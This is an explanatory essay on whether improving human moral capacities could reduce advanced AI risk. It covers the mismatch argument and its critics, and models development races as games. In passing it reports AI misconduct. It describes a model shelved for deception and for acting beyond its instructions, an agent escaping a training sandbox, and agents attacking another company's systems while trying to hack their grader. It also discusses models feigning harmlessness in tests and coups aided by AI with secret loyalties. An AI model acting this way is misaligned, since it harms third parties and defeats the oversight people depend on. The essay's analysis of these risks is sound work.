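# Can improving human moral capacities be a serious response to advanced AI risk?

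## What does improving moral capacities mean, and which AI risks are in question?

Moral enhancement is any deliberate improvement of the abilities that underlie moral conduct. Parents and teachers have always attempted it, but the term belongs to a debate that took shape around 2008, when some philosophers began to argue that drugs, brain stimulation or genetic intervention might improve people morally where upbringing works too slowly or fails. Two of them, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, hold that people cannot safely manage modern technology with a moral psychology that evolved for small groups, and that humanity's survival therefore depends on making people morally better. *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) reports that the dangers they had in mind were global warming and weapons of mass destruction. Advanced AI is a less obvious case for their argument, because the danger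 comes partly from how machines behave, not just from how people do.

### One decision and the abilities it needs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI gave up a model that, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, promised a major improvement over its predecessor, especially in handling tasks without human help. That improvement and the model's faults may have been related. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays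 latest model over security concerns*, writes that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Suppose the head of a laboratory like this one has the test results and a launch is a few weeks away. What does she need to decide well?

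She has to judge whether a tendency to deceive, seen in tests, outweighs the good the model would do for its users. People often see what they ought to do and then fail to do it, so she must also care enough to act on her judgement even if she loses money and standing. She has to control impulses, such as the urge to respond to a rival's launch or to interpret an ambiguous result in the way that suits her. And she has to care about distant people, including strangers abroad, people who will never use the product and people not yet born. These four abilities (moral judgement, motivation, self-control and concern for distant people) are the moral capacities.

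Philosophers disagree about which moral capacities matter most. *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on the design of AI moral advisers, builds on a minimal definition under which something counts as moral enhancement only if it improves a person's motives. This definition doesn't specify which motives are good. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), one of the papers that started the debate, Thomas Douglas points out that some people prize beliefs reached by correct reasoning, while others prize emotions such as sympathy. He adds that the right change may differ from person to person. More sympathy might help a callous executive, but it might lead one who already feels strongly for her own staff to release a risky AI model for their sake.

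The laboratory head also needs to understand the tests, which takes a different sort of ability. Cognitive enhancement is the improvement of memory, reasoning or general intelligence, by whatever means. It overlaps with moral enhancement, since working out who will get hurt takes intelligence, but one can improve without the other. If an executive cares only about her position, greater intelligence makes her better at defending the release. *AI as IA* (2025) separates both kinds of enhancement from the plain use of AI as an intellectual aid, which it considers more open to worries about mental atrophy. Someone may make better decisions with good analytical software without being any wiser once the software is gone.

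External pressures can also affect what she does. She might withhold the model out of conscience, or because she fears a lawsuit, or because the government is watching. OpenAI made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and no public evidence settles which motives moved the people there. Their motives hardly matter to anyone the model might have harmed, but they matter a good deal for defining moral improvement. Rewards, punishments and mere conformity to norms do not by themselves make anyone a better moral agent, as *Rage against the authority machines* argues, because they change a person's circumstances rather than the person. The boundary between the two is blurry, though. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, mentions the view that people should improve their moral capacities by adopting institutions that encourage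 good motives. For example, engineers at a laboratory where they can report bad results without penalty might become more honest after some years.

Four routes to better decisions are worth comparing. The biomedical route, moral bioenhancement, uses drugs, brain stimulation or genetic intervention. The educational route relies on schooling, professional training and practice. The AI-assisted route takes two forms. One is an artificial moral adviser, a system meant to help a person reach better moral judgements. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) likens such an adviser to Socrates, who improved other people's judgement by talking with them. The other is AI-assisted deliberation, in which AI summarises, mediates or drafts while a group of people decides. The institutional route changes rules, incentives and checks through laws, audits, liability or agreements between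 developers, and it can improve decisions without making anyone morally better.

### Five sources of AI risk

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It requires neither consciousness nor malice, as Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's main policy statement of that September, points out. GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct in testing looks like a mild case. The severe case is a permanent loss of control, and Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, lay out the reasoning behind it:

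1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and they might then be unable to control it.
2. A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so an uncontrollable system could have goals that conflict with human values.
3. Almost any intelligent system is likely to converge on certain subgoals, whatever its final goal, and some of these work against human interests.
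4. So people could build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

Critics have disputed several of these steps. The first often relies on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. David Chalmers has suggested that this process could stall because further improvements might take more effort than they are worth, or because designers might not give the system a motive to improve itself. The argument also concludes only that such a system is possible, and Vold and Harris decline to estimate how probable it is.

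Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a public document on the company's legal obligations, covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation and the risk that AI will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In these cases the model may do exactly what its user wants, so an aligned model can still be dangerous.

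A few people could also seize power without any AI disobeying its instructions. Rulers and company heads have always depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse to cooperate. If a handful of people with a large computer can do the work of thousands of experts, such refusals will do much less to stop them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman list competition among the things that prevent a concentration of power. Relying on competition is awkward, because it also drives the race to develop AI.

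In a development race, each developer moves faster than it thinks safe because others might get ahead, and this can happen even if nobody involved is reckless or wicked. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and reports its argument that cautious laboratories will fall behind without shared rules. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it also describes the problem accurately.

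Value lock-in, the slowest of the dangers and the hardest to picture, means that one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, perhaps because powerful AI systems enforce it or keep reproducing it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) observes that moral attitudes on many issues have changed within a few decades, so today's attitudes are probably not final, and people may be committing grave wrongs now without seeing them. If humanity builds strong AI without stopping to reconsider its values, the values it happens to hold at the time could spread into the future, along with their faults.

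These dangers make each other worse. A race leaves less time for tests that might catch misalignment, and a small group that has seized power could lock in its own values. The dangers also differ in severity. Vold and Harris distinguish global catastrophes from existential risks, which would end humanity or, on most definitions, permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Permanent lock-in of bad values might count as existential even if nobody died, whereas a terrible cyberattack could fall well short of that threshold.

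### Why developers and governments treat the risks as live

By autumn 2026 AI systems could do a good deal of skilled work unsupervised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes, even in well-defended systems, and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. According to Lehane, AI agents could also complete some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and were already speeding up parts of the development of the next generation of models. Lehane adds that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems drive successive generations on their own, was not happening.

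Developers responded by calling for constraints on their own industry, which would be unusual in most industries. According to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Altman and Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and needed common standards and closer cooperation with governments. The November statement by Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first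 limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Lehane wrote on 9 September that several safety proposals were taking shape in the US Congress. California's legislature had passed bills on independent assessment of AI risks, standards for AI auditors and screening by gene-synthesis companies, and those bills were awaiting the governor's decision.

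Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to describe its products as powerful and may prefer rules that bind its competitors as well. Those motives do not easily explain the shelved model and the September pause, because both disadvantaged the company. These decisions suggest that people with access to the systems believe in the danger enough to accept some losses for the sake of caution, but they do not establish that a catastrophe is likely.

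### What a serious response would have to do

To count as a serious response, any of the four routes has to reach the people who matter, change their conduct enough, arrive in time, survive competition and be legitimate. The conditions about conduct and legitimacy resemble criteria in the general debate on moral enhancement, where Berber judges proposals by their effectiveness, their respect for autonomy and their influence on people's own moral skills. The conditions about reach, timing and competition come from the situation in AI.

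Whom a programme reaches matters because influence over AI is so uneven. A programme could make millions of citizens kinder and still miss the few dozen executives, board members and officials who decide on AI releases. To reduce misuse, it would have to reach people who want to do harm, and they are unlikely to volunteer.

Those who are reached must then act differently. Berber argues that a method aimed at moral character or capacities should eventually change behaviour. This is a demanding test, since a person can score higher on an empathy questionnaire and still approve a risky launch. The change must also be large enough to affect decisions. A release decision is usually yes or no, so an executive who becomes slightly more scrupulous may still make all the same decisions.

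Some methods are too slow to help, almost regardless of their merits. Even if a genetic intervention in embryos worked perfectly, it would be decades before the people born from them could lead AI laboratories, and forecasts of AI progress give little assurance that the important decisions will come that late.

An improvement must also last under pressure from rivals. Suppose the laboratory head becomes more scrupulous and delays her model. A less scrupulous competitor may take the market, or her own board may replace her, and either way the risk stays the same. Changing everyone at once would avoid this, but it would make the condition about reach far harder to meet.

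Legitimacy concerns who may change whom, and by what right. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, a 2021 paper, Francisco Lara argues that altering people's moral emotions against their will is inadmissible paternalism. Lara objects even when people consent, because a technique aimed directly at attitudes bypasses their reasoning. Legitimacy is also a political matter, since anyone who can decide what counts as morally better and impose it holds a power similar to the one that makes a takeover by a few people frightening. Institutions need legitimacy too, and Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules.

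How strictly the five conditions apply depends on what "serious" means. A main response would have to do most of the work of keeping AI safe, so it needs to meet all five for the dangers it claims to address. A supplement can do less, for example by making inspectors harder to bribe or engineers readier to report a bad test, provided that other measures supply the rest. A long-term investment might not make the next AI release safer but still improve the choices people make twenty or fifty years from now, which could matter for value lock-in if those choices remain open. The same method might therefore fail as a main response but be well worth funding as a long-term investment. Legitimacy applies equally strictly in all three cases, because even a slow or modest programme changes people who may not want to be changed.

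## Has technological power outgrown human moral psychology?

The mismatch between evolved moral psychology and modern technology gives Persson and Savulescu's case its name, the mismatch argument. They first made it in 2008, in a paper on the dangers of cognitive enhancement, and three years later the philosopher John Harris attacked it. Harris favours making people more intelligent by biomedical means but opposes making them morally better that way, partly because he thinks it would take away their freedom to do wrong. His critique reproduces the five claims in which Persson and Savulescu summarised their case. They run roughly as follows:

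1. Causing great harm is comparatively easy, and much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, and all the more if cognitive enhancement speeds it up, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions.
3. A huge population is bound to contain a few people immoral enough to want harm on that scale, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement of the necessary extent is not yet possible and is unlikely to become possible soon.
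5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of weapons of mass destruction likelier, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement arrives.

The words "in one respect" matter because Harris took the argument as a bet against science as a whole. In their reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu object that they never tried to settle the overall balance of good and harm. They do mention their stronger speculation that technological development since about the middle of the twentieth century has been for the worse, all things considered, as long as people can't handle its most destructive products responsibly. But they don't want research to stop, since any new means of moral enhancement would have to come from it.

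In the same reply, Persson and Savulescu predict that many more people, perhaps millions, will gain the power this century to destroy life on Earth. They list AI among the means, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology and cyberterrorism. They give AI only a few words there and do not distinguish between a person misusing an AI system and a system that nobody controls.

### What evolution may have left behind

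Savulescu and Persson use evolution, which the five claims don't mention, to explain why people are not already good enough to be trusted with such power. In a 2012 magazine article called *Moral Enhancement*, the same title as Douglas's paper, they point out that for most of its history the human species lived in close-knit groups of no more than about 150 people. Someone in such a group could affect only a few acres and a few neighbours, and moral feelings adapted to that range.

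People care most about their families and friends, and they tend to mistrust strangers and play down their misfortunes. They also care more about next week than about the next century, even when only their own interests are at stake. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, suggest that this bias helped people reproduce, because the most urgent threats usually lie in the near future. Sympathy also depends little on how many people are suffering. One visible sufferer can arouse as much sympathy as a crowd, and a report about unknown victims arouses very little. People also feel less responsible for an outcome when they are one of many who contributed to it.

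All these tendencies might weaken the conscience of, for example, an engineer who helps to release a risky AI model. She is one of several hundred contributors. Any victims would be strangers, harmed some years from now, and she would know them only as a number in a risk assessment.

### Is it easier to harm than to benefit?

Harris found the claim about harm "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu defend it by pointing out that anyone who has a car and lives in a densely populated area could kill a number of people on any day by driving into a crowd. Hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many lives in a day, because that requires many people already in danger and a rescuer who happens to be able to remove the danger. Harris had cited Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who helped to foil a bombing in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare and beyond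 the rescuer's control.

Donations are a harder case for them, since people in rich countries can save many lives at little cost to themselves. They answer that this also depends on special circumstances, namely vast global inequality and efficient charities that other people have built. A fair comparison, they argue, would have to include equally efficient "harm" agencies and a world without the laws and safety measures that stop pilots, doctors and chefs from misusing their positions. That is a fair answer, but it also exposes a limit of the car example. Millions of people drive past crowds every day and hardly any steer into one, so the ease of doing harm is by itself weak evidence of how often people will do it.

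Persson and Savulescu also argue that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good, even where the two are equally easy. A life depends on countless conditions, and they compare it to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. The killer takes away all the good in her future, whereas the rescuer supplies only one of the many conditions for it.

This inference doesn't fit well with their own definition, under which an act benefits someone if it leaves her better off than she would have been without it. If a woman would have drowned but is rescued and lives forty more good years, the rescuer has benefited her by as much as a murderer would have harmed her by taking those years away. The house of cards example supports the more modest conclusion that a careless intervention is more likely to damage a complex system than to improve it, because such a system can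 fail in many more ways than it can work.

Harris's best counterexample is probably the smallpox vaccine, because a permanent preventive measure may eventually save more lives than the disease ever took. Persson and Savulescu respond that saving lives this way takes more effort than killing on the same scale. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Eradicating it took sophisticated medical research and a World Health Organization campaign from 1967 to 1977 that had to succeed in every country, however badly governed. They argue that a deliberate release could kill as many people much faster and would take less medical knowledge. Their comparison understates the benefits of eradication, which have kept growing for almost fifty years without another campaign. But it does support their point about effort, and they add that protection against one disease leaves people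 exposed to other weapons.

Harris also argued that if a madman could destroy the world in an instant with a doomsday machine, a good person could save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu have a better answer to this argument. Destroying the world would be what they call Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No act could do a corresponding amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Even if someone stops the madman, another madman or an asteroid could still destroy the world later.

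### The arithmetic of a dangerous few

A short calculation shows how much danger a few people can create in a large population. Let N be the number of people who have the means to cause a catastrophe, and let p be the probability that any one of them does so within some period, say a decade. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p. If their choices are independent, the probability that everybody refrains is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one person causes a catastrophe is

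1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nobody knows the real values of N and p, but invented ones show how the formula behaves:

| People with the means (N) | Probability for each (p) | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 39% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% |

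If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, even though almost all of them are harmless. Halving each person's chance would be a remarkable success for any programme of moral improvement, but the overall risk would still be 39%. Cutting each person's chance by 90% would reduce the overall risk to 9.5%, but if technology then gave ten times as many people the means to cause a catastrophe, it would return to 63%.

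The last row is a problem for the mismatch argument because keeping the means away from 90% of people does as much good as cutting p by 90%, without changing anyone's character. Persson and Savulescu see almost no chance of reversing the spread of destructive power, so they hope instead to control its use. They may be right about knowledge that has already spread, but it doesn't follow that every new technology will spread the same way.

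The table also treats everyone as equally dangerous, which is false. Suppose all the danger comes from a hundred people, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is again about 63%. Making the other 999,900 people much kinder would not change that, while halving the danger from the hundred would reduce it to 39%. So a moral improvement programme has to reach the most dangerous people, not just raise the average.

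Independence is also a strong assumption, so the 63% is an illustration rather than a forecast. Real attackers recruit and imitate one another, and a war can make many people more dangerous at once. For a given average p, this clustering makes at least one catastrophe less likely than the formula implies, because the catastrophes are concentrated in a few very bad scenarios. In the extreme case where a million people would either all act or all refrain, the chance would be only one in a million.

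Harris objected that stupid or incompetent people with access to terrible weapons are a danger too, not only wicked people. Persson and Savulescu agree, and reply that they regard moral enhancement as necessary for removing the danger, not as sufficient. In the formula, p includes accidents, which kind people can also cause.

### Good motives and bad futures

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. MacAskill observes that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Even atrocities usually serve some other end, such as power or status. He takes this as a reason to think that an extremely good future is much more likely than an extremely bad one.

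Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept the observation about motives but not the optimism. They argue that even if the very best future is likelier than the very worst, a moderately bad future might be likelier than either. People who want good things for themselves and their families can do great damage to others as a means or a side effect. For example, a government might use nuclear weapons to gain power without valuing anyone's death. People also make mistakes, and if harming is easier than benefiting, mistakes will more often make things worse. The harm may also outweigh the gain, because the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, and losses such as death are permanent while a good life needs constant upkeep.

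Good motives don't guarantee good results, so Persson and Savulescu are right that MacAskill's optimism doesn't follow from his observation. It is less clear that they establish pessimism. People also learn from accidents, repair damage and build safeguards, and the fact that things are easy to break doesn't show how often those efforts will fail.

The exchange also changes who needs improving. The main danger identified in 2008 was a rare person who wants mass death, and raising the average person's moral capacities does nothing about that. The danger identified in 2024 is ordinary partiality, which affects how millions of people vote, shop and run companies. A moderate improvement in the average could help here, because many small changes in conduct add up.

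MacAskill and his critics, Persson and Savulescu, agree that values can lock in. MacAskill thinks values are often open to change early on and rigid later, so concern for the distant future might become fixed if people adopted it soon enough. He warns that the same process in the eighteenth century would have made slavery permanent. Persson and Savulescu doubt that longtermism will ever lock in worldwide, because an ideal about people whom nobody alive will meet doesn't move most people very much. Even MacAskill admits that he took a long time to accept it. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people first have to become less partial through moral enhancement, and perhaps better at predicting consequences through cognitive enhancement.

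### How fixed is human partiality?

All this assumes that partiality will stay roughly as it is unless somebody finds a new way to reduce it. Buchanan and Powell dispute that assumption in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They accept that human morality evolved amid competition between groups, but an evolved adaptation can still be flexible. Whether people can change their moral outlook depends on how their psychology works now. Scientists who fully understood that would learn nothing more about what can change by studying its evolutionary history.

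Buchanan and Powell compare human hostility towards outsiders to the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. People, in their view, develop narrow and hostile moralities when they grow up amid signs that other groups are dangerous, such as infectious disease, scarcity or propaganda. In safer and richer conditions, their concern can extend to outsiders. Britain abolished the slave trade and then slavery in its empire, at considerable cost to itself. Countries have restricted experiments on animals, and international law now recognises human rights. Most of this happened within about 250 years and without biomedical help. Buchanan and Powell call such inclusive morality a "luxury good", because it spreads only in favourable conditions and can erode if harsh ones return.

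They also find the case for moral bioenhancement inconsistent. Applying it worldwide would take political unity, enforcement and broad social agreement, all of which would be huge cultural achievements. If cultural change can achieve that much, it can hardly be too weak to deal with the original dangers.

Persson and Savulescu replied to an article version of this argument in 2017 and to the book in 2019. They object that the comparison with water fleas explains only a fragment of human partiality. Nobody neglects future generations because they pose a threat, they argue, and parents don't prefer their own children out of fear of other people's. Nepotism also flourishes at royal courts, where only power, status and attractive partners are scarce. Persson and Savulescu also distrust the evidence of progress. EU law calls for full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings, yet farms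 in the EU breed and kill billions of them. Few rich democracies had at that time reached the United Nations' target of giving 0.7% of GDP to reduce global inequality.

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, add that groups can stop being hostile without becoming morally concerned for each other. Two groups may trade peacefully because both profit, without either caring what happens to the other once the profit is gone. They say they claimed that there has been less moral progress than scientific progress, not that there has been little moral progress. People can still learn about ethics from the Buddha and Socrates, whereas the physics of that time is hopelessly out of date. On the inconsistency, they point out that a person in a calm moment can foresee that she will later give in to temptation and take steps to prevent it. People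 with some moral motivation might therefore choose to acquire more. They admit that they can't fully solve the problem of morally imperfect people having to develop and apply the remedy, but this problem affects every method of moral enhancement.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Buchanan and Powell keep biomedical means as one possible tool, while Persson and Savulescu call their proposal "cautious" and do not claim that biomedical means are the most important. Buchanan and Powell argue that people can criticise their own biases towards kin and the near future, and build rules against them. For example, many organisations now restrict nepotism, and liability law makes companies consider later consequences. Persson and Savulescu respond that voters must first want such rules, and that the threat of punishment works through selfish motives. The second objection is more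 relevant to whether people have become morally better than to whether they are safe.

The two replies are also in some tension. In 2017 Persson and Savulescu accused Buchanan and Powell of grossly underestimating how many moral attitudes are hard-wired. In 2019 they maintained that they see moral attitudes as more open to culture and reasoning than their critics do. Perhaps both can be true, if people will always put their own children first but can learn to give strangers more than they do now. But the more people can learn to give, the weaker the case for intervening in their biology.

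Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, doubt that the evolutionary story adds anything to the argument. They argue that philosophers first decide which human tendencies they regard as a problem and then describe those tendencies as leftovers from the Stone Age. The economist Friedrich Hayek did this when he called the desire for a just distribution of wealth an atavism that threatened the market. They also note that researchers still dispute whether warfare between early human groups was as common as this story requires, and they criticise Buchanan and Powell on that point too.

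In *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, Fabiano (2020) argues for pursuing both, because neither is certain enough to rely on alone. The flexibility of human moral psychology doesn't make new methods unnecessary, because traditional progress can be slow and bloody. The United States abolished slavery only through a civil war, and the Iraq War, which Fabiano counts as an attempt to spread democracy, cost over a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Even if there are fewer wars, one rogue state with a powerful enough technology could cause a global catastrophe. Fabiano writes that moral enhancement could fix everything only if everyone took it, while Buchanan and Powell's approach requires every society with technology that powerful to be a liberal democracy.

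This is a reasonable case for funding research. The comparison with political change is less convincing, because it weighs what political change has actually required against what a technology that doesn't exist might require. Fabiano suggests that a device that made defenders of slavery see slaves as their equals could have prevented the American Civil War. But slave owners had strong reasons to refuse it, and forcing it on them might have started the same war.

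### Which premises hold for advanced AI

The argument can most easily do without its evolutionary premise. It only needs people today to care too little about strangers, large numbers of people and the distant future, whatever the origin of these habits. That claim plainly applies to decisions about AI. The argument also assumes that the habits barely respond to culture. Buchanan and Powell's examples make this look doubtful, although nobody has shown that culture can change the habits quickly enough.

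A modest version of the claim that harming is easier than benefiting is true, but how far it applies to AI varies from case to case. In computer security, an attacker may need only one flaw, while the defender has to find and fix them all. But defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and a single fix can protect millions of machines.

The argument that a few dangerous people could cause great harm fits the misuse of AI quite well, but it doesn't show that moral enhancement is necessary. The number of people with the means to cause such harm depends partly on who can use the most capable models and with what safeguards. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, that number rises and nobody can easily reduce it. While a model stays on its developer's own computers, the number still depends partly on decisions about access and safeguards.

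Far fewer people make the decisions inside the laboratories. If thirty people each had a one-in-thirty chance of making a catastrophic decision, the overall chance would be about 64%, much the same as with a million people at one in a million each. A programme could at least reach thirty well-known people. But they probably don't want a catastrophe, so the relevant worry is the one from the exchange with MacAskill, that decent people do great harm through partiality, haste or error.

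The mismatch argument applies least well to misalignment, because it is about people's motives and a misaligned AI system can cause harm that nobody wanted. More conscientious developers might test such a system for longer, or decide not to build it, but being more conscientious would not give them the knowledge to correct its aims.

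## Which AI risks would better motives reduce?

In mid-2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI being callous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage.

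Better motives would reduce misalignment mainly by making developers more cautious, and how much this would help depends on how hard alignment is technically. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. If Lifland is right, even a very patient laboratory could not make the risk very small without an international agreement.

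The quality of the tests also limits how much caution can help. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A clever model may pretend to be harmless or incapable during testing, and the testers have to run the model before they know whether that is safe. So a developer who cares deeply about safety could do every test honestly and still release a dangerous model. She could decide not to build it, but then the risk depends on what other developers do.

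Moral improvement is more likely to reduce misuse by changing developers' motives than attackers', since attackers are unlikely to volunteer for it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. A more scrupulous company would presumably spend more on building and testing safeguards. This would make its own models safer, but an attacker could still use a less scrupulous company's model.

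### Leaders who want power

A seizure of power depends much more directly on character, because somebody has to want it. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) call people "malevolent" if they have strongly elevated levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that such people often rise to power, perhaps because they crave it more than others. A malevolent leader of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs, skip precautions and make threats.

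Althaus and Baumann caution that although Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits, political instability and extremist ideologies may explain their atrocities better. Historians may also notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. Still, some people who rose to power within autocratic regimes, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, used it relatively well, which suggests that a leader's character can make a real difference where there are few other checks.

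Advanced AI could remove some of the remaining checks on power. *AI-enabled coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. They might make a whole AI workforce loyal to themselves, build secret loyalties into AI systems, or restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a small group. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators still depend on other people. Better motives among soldiers and officials therefore offer some protection until AI takes over their work.

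Improving leaders could prevent a coup, but it matters which capacity improves. Althaus and Baumann think callous people with good impulse control are probably more dangerous than impulsive ones, who are more likely to get caught. More self-control might therefore make a malevolent leader better at plotting. Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for malevolence, and want researchers to develop measures of it that a clever liar can't manipulate, so that organisations could keep malevolent people out of powerful positions. For this risk, choosing leaders well looks more promising than improving bad ones.

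Good motives don't rule out a coup either. A leader might seize power because she believes her rivals would use it worse. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to carry it out, at a time when few people could control them. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, whatever the plotter's intentions.

### Values that might last

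With value lock-in, alignment can make human morality more important, the reverse of the usual relation. The values of the people who control AI systems may matter enormously to the long-term outcome if the systems obey them, but make little difference if the systems ignore them.

Suppose that better values among the people who control AI would raise the chance of a good long-term outcome from 50% to 70%, but only if AI obeys them. If the chance of obedience is 20%, better values add 4 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. If it is 90%, they add 18 points. Technical progress on alignment therefore makes moral improvement more valuable.

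The clearest danger is the one Althaus and Baumann describe, in which obedient AI helps make a malevolent dictator's rule permanent. But sincere people with mistaken values could also do lasting damage, and stronger motivation might even make them more eager to entrench those values. Better moral judgement would help most here, especially a willingness to admit that one may be wrong and to leave later generations free to decide differently.

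### A race between two developers

In a development race, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, so improving one person's motives may achieve very little. The simplest illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both do worse by pursuing their own interests than by cooperating.

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and holding back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These illustrative payoffs count only what the developers gain for themselves. A selfish developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two selfish developers therefore both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

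Now suppose each developer also cares about its rival and adds *a* times the rival's payoff to its own. A developer with *a* = 0 is purely selfish, and one with *a* = 1 cares about its rival as much as about itself.

| The rival's choice | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Holding back is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 0 + 5a | 1 + a | a > 1/4 |
| Holds back | 3 + 3a | 5 + 0a | a > 2/3 |

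A developer needs much less altruism to give way to a racing rival than to pass up an advantage over one that is holding back. At a = 0.5, holding back against a racing rival is worth 2.5 and racing is worth 1.5, so the developer holds back. Against a rival that holds back, holding back is worth 4.5 and racing is worth 5, so the developer races. The game has become a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way.

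The game has two stable outcomes, in each of which one developer races and the other holds back. If neither knows which will give way, each may choose partly at random. In the balanced case, each holds back with probability 2/3, so the chance that both do is only 44% (4/9). Half-altruistic developers treat each other better than selfish ones do, but at least one will usually still race, and one may be enough to cause a disaster. Restraint becomes the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if a exceeds 2/3 for both developers.

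If only one developer's motives improve, the selfish developer still races. An improved developer whose a is below 1/4 also races, so nothing changes. Above 1/4, it holds back and gets 0 while its rival gets 5, even if it is perfectly altruistic. The danger then comes from the less scrupulous developer, which has also gained money and influence for the next round.

Rival governments may start from a worse position than selfish companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an arms race in which each economy values its own AI capability minus its opponent's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". This corresponds to a negative value of *a* in the game above. At *a* = −0.5, racing is better than holding back by 3 points if the rival races and by 3.5 if it holds back, compared with 1 and 2 points for selfish players. A programme of moral improvement would have to overcome this hostility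 before it could create goodwill.

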